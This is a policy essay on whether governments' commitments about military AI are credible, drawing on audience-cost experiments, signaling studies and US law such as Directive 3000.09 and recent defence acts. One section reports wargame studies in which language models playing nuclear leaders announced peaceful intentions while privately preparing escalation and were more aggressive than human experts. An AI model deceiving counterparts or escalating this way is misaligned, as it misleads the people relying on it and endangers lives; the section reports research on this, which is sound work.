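Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of inconsistency by comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Approval of presidents who used force was 12 points lower if they had promised not to, and approval of those who stayed out was 22 points lower if they had threatened to fight.

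A leader deciding whether to break a promise needs to compare breaking it with keeping it. In the table, leaders lose 24 points for breaking a threat but only 10 for breaking a promise of restraint.

The excuse was that new information had shown the original policy to be against American interests and that military experts agreed with the change. This excuse removed the whole penalty for breaking the promise to stay out, and a president who used it to withdraw a threat was more popular than one who carried out the threat. A follow-up survey tested the two parts separately. Each reduced the penalty, and new intelligence reduced it slightly more than expert agreement did.

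Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) were the first to test the excuse of new information on broken threats, and found a similar but weaker effect. Levy and colleagues report that 33% of respondents in that study approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% approved of one who made a threat and withdrew it after receiving new information. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the excuse at least removed the penalty. Evers (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, likewise found that a president can reduce the punishment by appealing to America's interest.

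Many respondents who had read nothing about new information assumed the president had received some, and so had an excuse. This assumption was 8 points more common among those judging the broken promise of restraint than among those judging the broken threat. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many people understood "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", because the promise set no conditions. The threat stated exactly what would trigger military action, which made a breach easier to recognise.

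Other research on broken assurances is mixed. An experiment with a similar design also found that the public punishes leaders who break a commitment to peace. But a 2023 replication of the study by Levy and colleagues did not find the penalty for joining a conflict after promising to stay out. That penalty may depend on the time and circumstances, and it was the smaller of the two in the original study.

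Researchers also disagree about why voters punish inconsistency. Levy and colleagues found that respondents worried mainly about whether other countries would believe future American promises, and that views of the president's competence had more limited effects. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), a political scientist's account of research with Nicholas Sambanis, reports instead that audiences care more about a leader's apparent competence than about the nation's reputation.

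This disagreement matters for AI because a leader who successfully breaks an AI promise should still lose support if voters care about their country's credibility, but might become more popular if voters care about competence. Levy and colleagues did not say how the president's decision turned out, so their results can't show which would happen.

### Foreign reactions to a broken assurance

Other countries can also punish a broken assurance by refusing to believe the next one. A survey experiment in May 2024 tested this on 1,515 American adults, representative of the country by gender, race and party. They read about a future dispute between China and Japan over Taiwan and the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. Some read that China announces a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and others that Japan does. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's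 earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in future.

Learning of the earlier commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of respondents likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two countries was significant on both measures. Americans seem to have judged a rival more harshly than an ally for similar behaviour, perhaps because they thought a stronger Japan would make the United States safer.

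Both halves of the sample read about the same build-up, so the drop came from the broken commitment and not from dislike of the weapons. An earlier experiment about the same islands also found that a past breach made China's assurances less believable, by about 0.30 points on a 5-point scale, but in that scenario China had also behaved more aggressively in the past. The 2024 scenario was a hard test because there was no immediate crisis, the United States was not a party to the dispute and the commitment was vague, all of which made a reaction less likely.

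The damage was narrow, however. The survey also asked about support for the country's change of policy, willingness to work with its government, trust in its government, and trust in its citizens. Across these four measures for each of the two countries, only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant fall. Willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country, and no measure showed a larger fall for China than for Japan. If a state is caught breaking an AI promise, others might therefore doubt its next promise but still work with it on subjects where they need its help.

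The experiment measured how ordinary people react when somebody tells them about a broken promise. It didn't test whether a government that expected this reaction would keep its promises, or whether a rival would trust that government more for that reason.

If Chinese and allied observers reacted as these Americans did, the United States would lose the most credibility with China, which already trusted it least, by breaking a promise about military AI. US allies have more cooperation to withdraw, but they might react less, especially if the new systems also protected them.

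### Who could punish a Chinese leader?

In records of military disputes, democracies appear to be no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies, although on Fearon's account promises from an authoritarian government should be less credible than those from a democracy. Elites in an autocracy can punish the leader if they have the incentive and the ability to act together. This makes the leader's statements credible only if foreign governments can see that such punishment is possible.

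In China, senior Communist Party officials and military commanders would be best placed to punish a leader who broke an assurance about AI. The commanders would probably know about the breach because they would be running the forbidden programme, which would also make them unlikely to object. Officials responsible for trade or diplomacy would have more reason to object, since they would have to deal with the foreign reaction, but they might not know about the breach. Anyone who knew and objected would still have to find allies without alerting the leader.

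American officials would have difficulty seeing any of this. They might notice that a Chinese official had disappeared from public life, but they could seldom tell whether the reason was an argument about AI, a corruption case or a struggle over promotion. They could therefore dismiss a promise that powerful people in Beijing would enforce, or rely on one that nobody would enforce.

Nationalist protests are easy to see from abroad. Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that they can make a Chinese government's signals credible because they are risky to allow and politically damaging to suppress. Beijing allowed anti-American protests after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which made its anger more convincing. It prevented such protests after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, which suggested that it wanted a settlement.

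Protesters of this kind punish weakness, however. People who would denounce the government for giving way over an island are unlikely to denounce it for breaking a promise to limit its weapons. Nationalism could therefore make it harder for Beijing to promise restraint on AI, while adding nothing to the public backlash if it broke the promise. The government can also manage public opinion to some extent. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), a survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that some justifications could reduce public disapproval of de-escalating a crisis.

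### Audience costs in real crises

Researchers who have looked for audience costs in real crises have found few. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of them, according to the reference article *Audience cost*. A separate search of crises since 1945 found hardly any. In the few cases where they played a secondary part, the public was already hawkish before the leader made any threat.

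That search suggested several reasons. Leaders avoid unambiguous commitments because they consider them imprudent. Voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said, and they care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Authoritarian governments that receive such commitments do not perceive the risk of domestic punishment in the way the theory requires. This is a problem for American assurances to China, because even a real domestic penalty won't reassure a government that doesn't believe in it.

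President Obama's warning to Syria is one of the better examples of a leader who did suffer politically for backing down. In 2012 he said that the movement or use of chemical weapons there would "change my calculus", but he did not say what the United States would do. When it became clear about a year later that the Syrian government had used them, he chose a diplomatic solution over military force and was heavily criticized. He later told a journalist that backing down had hurt him politically.

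Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid commitments they expect to break. If 30 leaders expect that they would have to back down from a public threat, and 28 of them stay silent or choose vaguer words, historians will find only two broken threats, however severely voters would have punished the other 28. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which imaginary presidents break their word. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) instead estimates audience costs indirectly, using a statistical model of how states escalate and end disputes.

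The reply explains why audience costs could be powerful and still hard to find. It is less encouraging for a rival interpreting leaders' statements, because if leaders avoid clear commitments for fear of audience costs, most of their statements won't expose them to those costs. For the same reason, the clear commitments they do make should be more informative. If a president facing an attentive public promised that no AI system would choose human targets without an officer's approval, a rival could infer that the president probably didn't expect to break the promise.

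### Would voters punish a broken AI promise?

None of these experiments involved a broken promise on AI. Applying their findings to AI requires assumptions about whether voters would hear about the breach, recognise it and object to it.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Research on trade supports the more general point that people judge the policy as well as the promise. *Promises or policies?* (2014) reports an experiment in which respondents who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little on learning that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade policy were affected. Clark's *Trade Rage* (2021) found that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay the tariffs.

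Voters who dislike autonomous weapons might still punish a government for building them. That could restrain the government, but it wouldn't make a promise not to build them more credible, since the government would face the same anger if it had promised nothing. A promise becomes more credible only if breaking it brings extra punishment.

AI's technical nature could increase that extra punishment. Many people have firm views on wars and tariffs, but fewer probably have them on how much of a targeting decision a machine may make. If the trade result applies to AI, these undecided voters are the most likely to care that the government broke its word. They are also the least likely to recognise a breach without help from journalists, opposition politicians or experts they trust.

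*Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* (Baum and Potter, 2013) argues that leaders can gain credibility from audience costs only if citizens have some way to learn about foreign policy failures. It points out that democracies differ on this, partly because electoral rules influence the number of major parties. For AI, the chance of finding out probably varies even more between promises within the same country. Anyone can notice that promised test results are missing, while a breach inside a classified command system may come out only through a leak.

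Together, these doubts shrink the penalty a leader can expect. Levy and colleagues found a 10-point gap between keeping and breaking a promise of restraint. If there is a 30% chance that the breach becomes public and a 50% chance that voters then accept that it was a breach, the expected penalty is only 1.5 points, about half the usual margin of error in an opinion poll. That would hardly deter a leader who thought the forbidden system would bring a real military advantage.

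An excuse could reduce the penalty further, and governments would have many to choose from in AI policy. A government could say that its rival had made a breakthrough, that it had intelligence about a secret programme, or that its own experts now considered the old limit unsafe. Any of these might be true, but voters could seldom check, because the evidence would usually be classified. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, respondents were given only a short statement that new information existed, which restored approval to 51%.

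A more explicit pledge could remove some of this protection. Levy and colleagues suggest testing promises with more explicit conditions, because the vagueness of "stay out" may have helped the president in their scenario. A government that wanted voters to hold it to an AI promise could state how long the promise would last, what evidence would release it and which independent body would examine that evidence. If the government then cited secret intelligence without going to that body, its critics could explain the breach to voters without describing how the AI system worked.

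## Experiments on how observers judge costly signals

A penalty for breaking an AI promise can reassure a rival only if the rival's officials notice it and draw the right conclusion. Signaling theory assumes that they will, and political scientists have tested this assumption by showing people signals with different costs and asking what they believe. Most of the signals in these experiments were threats.

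### Quek's four experiments

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in four separate experiments, with 1,707 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. They also read how much the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Each participant saw only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10.

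In the reducible-cost experiment, for example, X had already paid the cost and would get it all back by carrying out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. These were the average ratings:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Gain from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
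| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

A small cost made X's threat more credible only if X could recover the cost. With the other three kinds of cost, a threat that cost 2 scored slightly lower than a free one, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see that a country that paid only 2 had chosen not to pay more. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, and Quek's results fit that idea. A recoverable cost may work differently because it gives X a reason to act, even if the sum is small. Quek adds that people tend to take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain, which could make X more determined once it has paid. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

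This may help explain the long-standing puzzle of why states regularly send signals that are cheap and hardly improve their military position. Jervis observed that President Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were of this kind. Quek points out that they included civil defence and plans for fallout shelters, which would have offset part of their cost if war had come.

At a cost of 10, the gain was clear for sunk costs, smaller for tied hands and not statistically significant for installment costs. Quek infers that people discount future costs. They did so even though the text stated that X would pay. They would presumably discount a real ten-year budget for AI verification more heavily, because a later government could cancel it.

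Reducible costs raised ratings the most because they started from the lowest score, and at a cost of 10 they scored almost the same as tied hands. When the cost was 0, all four experiments described the same costless threat, yet the ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Since Quek assigned participants to the experiments at random, the wording probably caused most of that gap, which is larger than the gain from any type of cost except reducible costs. A threat described in the language of tied hands, but with no penalty, scored higher than one backed by the largest sunk cost. The way a government describes an AI commitment might similarly influence observers as much as what the commitment costs.

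In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of participants who read about a threat that cost X nothing thought X would probably carry it out.

### Senders follow the theory, receivers don't

In Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, people played signaling games for real rewards, some online and some in a laboratory with participants from MIT. Unlike survey participants, they stood to lose something by being wrong. The experiments randomly assigned senders high or low resolve, and a sender could pay to back up a threat. High-resolve senders were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A free threat deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

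The signal in these games cost only 2 on the same scale of 0 to 10, so the result agrees with the later finding that people ignore small sunk costs. But receivers were wrong to ignore this one, because Quek set the payoffs so that in the game's only equilibrium, resolved senders would pay and the others wouldn't. A receiver who worked through the game would have known that a sender who paid was resolved.

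Receivers who judge a signal by the size of its cost could misread AI declarations in two ways. First, they may dismiss an informative signal because its cost is small. In the earlier example, opening a test site was informative even though it cost a restrained state only 2. Second, they may believe a government is sincere because it spends heavily on a testing centre, even if an aggressive government would have built the same centre. The experiments don't establish that people would make the second mistake. The 2016 games had no high-cost signal, and participants in the later surveys had good reason to take a costly threat more seriously, because a state that is willing to fight usually values the prize more than a bluffer does.

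### Do politicians judge signals differently?

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested how members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and members of the public judge costly signals. Participants judged a crisis and then an alternative version of it. Sunk costs and tied hands each made both groups think a country was more resolved. These results support the theory more than the 2016 games do, because people who make such decisions for a living responded to costly signals.

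However, the legislators varied a great deal in how credible they found the same signal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy and not on their military or political experience. So a government can't assume that a veteran minister on the other side will read its AI commitments more accurately than a newcomer would.

Other evidence also suggests that politicians and the public react alike. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from an elite sample and one from the public in each pair. More than 98% of the pairs pointed in the same direction, and almost 90% did not differ in size. Larger gaps have appeared on nuclear weapons, so surveys of the public may be a poorer guide to how officials would judge a promise about AI in nuclear command.

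### Gestures of reassurance

Observers may judge threats and assurances differently. *Quick on the Draw* (2022) by Kim reports a survey experiment that tested both hostile and conciliatory signals on a representative sample of Americans. Participants took it as credible evidence of hostility when a state mobilised a small part of its army, but doubted that a state was being conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

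The experiment shows that people treat hostile and peaceful signals differently, but not how differently they should treat them, and the difference may be justified. Suppose that 5% of restrained states and 30% of aggressive ones would mobilise, while 40% of restrained states and 30% of aggressive ones would withdraw troops to look peaceful. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is restrained should lower that estimate to 14% after a mobilisation but raise it only to 57% after a withdrawal. These rates are invented, but aggressive states do have a motive to copy a peaceful gesture, while restrained states have little reason to copy a hostile one.

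A government that wants to reassure a rival about AI has to allow for this reaction, whether or not it is reasonable. One test of an autonomous weapon might undo the effect of cancelling several others.

Observers also disagree about the same gesture. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) used survey experiments on the American public to study how people's existing views affect how they interpret costly reassurance. Doves, who were already inclined to trust, accepted the gesture as evidence and changed their minds most, while hawks found reasons to dismiss it. As a result, the two groups' views moved further apart.

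Bayes' rule alone doesn't predict this. Suppose a hawk puts the chance that a rival is restrained at 20%, and a dove puts it at 70%. The rival then makes a gesture that restrained states are three times as likely to make as aggressive ones. If both observers accept that ratio, the hawk should move to 43% and the dove to 88%, which narrows the gap from 50 points to 45. But if the hawk thinks restrained states are only 1.25 times as likely to make the gesture, the hawk moves to 24% while the dove stays at 88%, and the gap widens to 64 points.

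A hawk may have good reasons for using a lower ratio, such as knowledge of past deceptions. The reasoning is motivated because the ratio depends on the conclusion the observer prefers. A reassuring gesture may have the least effect on the officials who decide whether to speed up a military AI programme. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun conclude that a sender needs to know something about the outlook of the people it wants to convince.

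### Threats backed by an AI launch system

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested a signal that uses AI for self-binding. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader can try to make the threat more believable by giving the decision to a machine that the prospect of retaliation won't deter. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

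The participants were British, and the scenario was a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All of them first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a threat from him to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, which either Putin would control or an AI system would launch automatically, depending on the version. The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

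| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

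The second and third studies were harder tests because they left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The members of parliament were still less willing to defy an automated threat, although they put the chance of nuclear use at just under 40% whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down.

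Making the threat explicit had a larger effect on the public than automating it did. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied a vague warning, compared with 56% for an explicit threat. But both explicit versions also stated that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order to his military, so the increase combines the effects of clearer wording and outside confirmation. It therefore doesn't show that clear wording alone would make AI declarations more credible, and few AI promises will have outside confirmation.

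Explicit threats also made the British public more afraid of Russia, more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. A state that used AI to make its threats more credible could expect its rivals to arm in response.

The results also bear on pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. If automation makes threats more effective, a state that gives it up loses some power to coerce, so the pledge isn't pure cheap talk. Judging by the responses of the members of parliament, the loss is real but modest. An automatic launch system can't frighten an opponent who doesn't know about it, so a state that wanted to use one for coercion would have to break its pledge openly. It could still automate in secret for other reasons, such as making sure it could retaliate after losing its leaders.

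### Simulated crises between AI models

Governments may also use AI to help interpret each other's signals. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring such uses, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In that study, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention in public and chose an action in private. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

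Models could make announcements without giving anything up, so a model that broke its word risked only its reputation. The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to escalate. They also used their opponents' records as evidence. One model considered whether a pattern of mismatched signals came from deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and assumed deception.

Payne found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides' signals were highly credible, and that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial Intelligence Under Nuclear Pressure*. The games provide much less evidence about credible assurances, because no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, models reduced the level of violence.

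The models' behaviour also changed when they faced a deadline. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games and won none of them. It won 75% of the games with a deadline, and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. An opponent that had judged it by the open-ended games would have badly mispredicted how it acted under a deadline. Similarly, a government that shows restraint in an ordinary year may act differently if it believes it has months left to win or lose an AI race.

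Some of the results may reflect how Payne built the simulation. The models' memories of their opponents faded over time, except of times when an opponent went far beyond what it had announced. Betrayals therefore stayed in memory longer than good conduct, which would make trust harder to rebuild. Twenty-one games are also too few to separate the effects of seven scenarios and three models, and newer models may behave differently.

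Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their decisions did not vary meaningfully with the opponent's characteristics. An AI adviser whose decisions barely depend on the opponent would be of little use for interpreting declarations.

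### When nobody states the cost

Participants in Quek's surveys read the exact cost of each threat, but a rival's analysts have to estimate it. If a government announces that it has cancelled a military AI programme, the analysts may not know how much it had spent, whether the programme was already failing or whether the staff have moved to a secret one. CSET warns that officials may misread signals about AI if they lack the context to assess capabilities in different areas of technology.

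Quek's scores give a rough idea of how much this uncertainty could matter. Suppose a state makes a threat with a sunk cost of 10, but analysts think it equally likely that the cost was only 2. If their judgement falls halfway between the scores for those two costs, it will be 3.63, barely above the 3.42 for a free threat. The doubt has removed three-quarters of the gain. With a reducible cost, the halfway score is about 4.50, compared with 3.11 for a free threat, so the same doubt removes only a quarter of the gain.

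If assurances work the same way, a government that can't prove how much an AI commitment costs should prefer one whose cost it can recover by keeping its word. But this is a large assumption, because the countries in Quek's experiment had no names, histories or allies, whereas an American analyst who reads a Chinese declaration starts with strong opinions about China. The participants in the surveys and games were American, Israeli or British, so the results don't directly show how officials in Beijing would read an American signal. Analysts would also have to believe that the sender could recover the cost only by keeping its word, which Quek told participants in the experiment.

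## How far a government's own law binds its AI declarations

A government that writes an AI promise into law can make it easier for outsiders to judge what consequences it would face for breaking the promise. A foreign analyst can then look up who may change the promise, by what procedure, and who must be told. In Quek's scheme, this counts as tying hands, because the government faces the consequences if it breaks or repeals the law.

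How strongly a government's own law binds it to its AI declarations depends greatly on the law's form. The table compares five forms of commitment in the United States, which publishes more of its rules on military AI than China or Russia does.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | Can the government waive or breach it in secret? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The speaker or a successor | At once | Yes | Voters and allies, and very rarely an international court |
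| Executive order | The president | In a day | Yes | The president's own subordinates |
| Departmental directive | The department's leaders | In a day, after any redrafting | Yes, unless a statute requires them to report it | The department's reviewers, and Congress through hearings and funding |
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or two-thirds of both houses | Usually months or years, unless it has an expiry date | Lawfully only if the statute allows it | Congress, and courts if somebody is entitled to sue |
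| Treaty | In practice, the president | Often six months after giving notice | Yes, if nobody inspects | The other parties, by retaliating or leaving |

Legal forms can't be ranked neatly by how firmly they bind a government. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty but has usually been able to withdraw from one without Congress, whereas repealing a statute normally requires both houses of Congress as well as the president.

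A rival also wants warning before a government abandons a commitment. One of Brundage's conditions for trusting a developer was that outsiders would see a change of plan early enough to react, and a public repeal gives rivals that chance. But a government that finds a law very hard to repeal has more reason to break it in secret, which gives rivals no warning.

### Speeches and executive orders

A speech normally has no legal force, but in 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had bound itself by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court found that France had meant to be bound, and it did not matter that no other state had promised anything in return. A government could in theory bind itself on military AI in the same way. However, the court can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United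 States, China and Russia do not accept it for disputes in general.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. President Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump then told agencies to identify actions they had taken under the old order that conflicted with his new policy, and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" them, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so foreign governments had several months of warning.

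Some executive orders last longer. In 1976, President Ford issued one banning political assassination, and a version of the ban is still in force. But later administrations have narrowed it by interpreting it to allow targeted killings in self-defence.

A president may also be able to depart from an order without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the reasoning of a secret Justice Department opinion. It held that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and need not issue a new one. On that view, a rival can't be sure that an order on AI still describes what the government does.

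Much of American AI policy has had no firmer basis than this. As of June 2025, Congress had passed no law creating broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defence, issued it in 2012, and the department replaced it with a revised version in January 2023.

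The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate autonomously. The requirement therefore doesn't mean that a person must control the weapon by hand, and a rival would be wrong to read it as a promise of a human decision before each shot.

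Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. Two of the officials sit on both panels. But the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't tie this exception to a war or a deadline, so a rival should expect the review to be weakest in a crisis, when the rival would most want it to work.

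The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the rule. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense examined an official statement that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. This meant that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or every weapon that did had received a waiver. Outsiders could not tell which was true, and the two explanations have opposite implications for how cautious the Pentagon is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the department silent about the reviews that October, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described it as "largely unforthcoming".

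Congress has gradually made secret departures harder. In successive annual defence acts, as Basumallik and colleagues set out, it added three duties:

- Since the act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why it did so.
- The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver.
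- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

The notice of a waiver goes to congressional committees, so a foreign government may never see it. The notice must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. The Pentagon could also use a waived weapon for a month, longer than many crises last, before the committees heard about the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon doesn't have to report extensions of a waiver, so a temporary exception could last for years without attracting new attention.

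These duties leave the Pentagon free to rewrite the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave it 90 days to update the directive and required a new review every year. The Office of Senator Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim as to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the 3 September deadline.

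Until it does, a rival has to plan around a rule that the Pentagon has said it will change. The revision need not loosen the rule in every respect. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that officials and commentators routinely mix up terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the update is a chance to tighten the definitions. Outsiders could more easily hold the Pentagon to a clearer rule, even if it permitted more weapons.

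Memos rank below directives, and staff might not treat them as binding. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including continuous monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the review's director as saying, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

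Ten projects are too few to show how common these lapses are, and some were at an early stage. But the survey gives a rival reason to be cautious about relying on declarations of process. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the memo, yet a foreign reader would have assumed more monitoring than some of the staff could confirm.

Waivers also exist outside the military. In autumn 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its own AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, even a prohibition. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must document the reasons and still can't override a law, a regulation or government-wide policy.

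### What Congress has commanded

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year to authorise the Pentagon's programmes. Members of both parties regard it as a bill that must pass, so they attach other measures to it, including most American law on military AI. How far a measure binds the government depends on its wording. A "sense of Congress" expresses an opinion, and a "statement of policy" declares an aim without necessarily ordering anyone to do anything, while "shall" normally creates a duty.

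The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 contained a section on AI and nuclear weapons. The section consists of a sense of Congress and a statement of policy, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This is much weaker than what the campaign group Encode, which helped to draft the section, claimed in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode wrote that the measure ensures human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

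The section bans no system, sets no test and requires no report. It concerns how people carry out a president's decision and leaves open how much AI may shape that decision. A president with a few minutes to decide could approve a launch recommended by an AI system, and this would not clearly depart from the policy.

The act for 2026 uses stronger language for a smaller task. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the defence secretary to set up a committee to prepare the Pentagon for AI more advanced than any that exists, up to artificial general intelligence. The committee "shall meet" at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

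These are real duties, but they concern procedure. The committee must describe guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", and the Pentagon doesn't have to adopt them. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and will end on 31 December 2027. The Pentagon had to create it by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee, so this doesn't prove that it missed the deadline.

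The duty to report waivers is more durable. Congress put it in the permanent code of laws on the armed forces, according to AGORA, so it will remain in force until Congress repeals it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and AI (2025 act) | Law | Nothing specific |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (2026 act) | Law until the end of 2027 | Create the committee, hold meetings and publish a report |
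| Notice of autonomous weapon waivers (2026 act) | Permanent law | Tell Congress within 30 days |
| Senate draft on autonomous weapons (2027 act) | Not law | Keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and follow set rules on human judgement |

The Senate's draft for 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026, would go much further (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would write the directive's review process into statute, require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and make the Pentagon keep records of how its systems select targets. It would also prohibit outright using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, which repeatedly uses the mandatory phrase "the Secretary shall ensure" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

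Even this draft has gaps. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill proposed to ban. It doesn't mention the directive's waiver, so the Pentagon might argue that the waiver survives. It would also leave checking that weapons work as expected to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds, so a rival would have reason to look at that budget before the text of the law.

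The House version is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the person responsible for each use of force. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate never voted on its own version because Democrats objected to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

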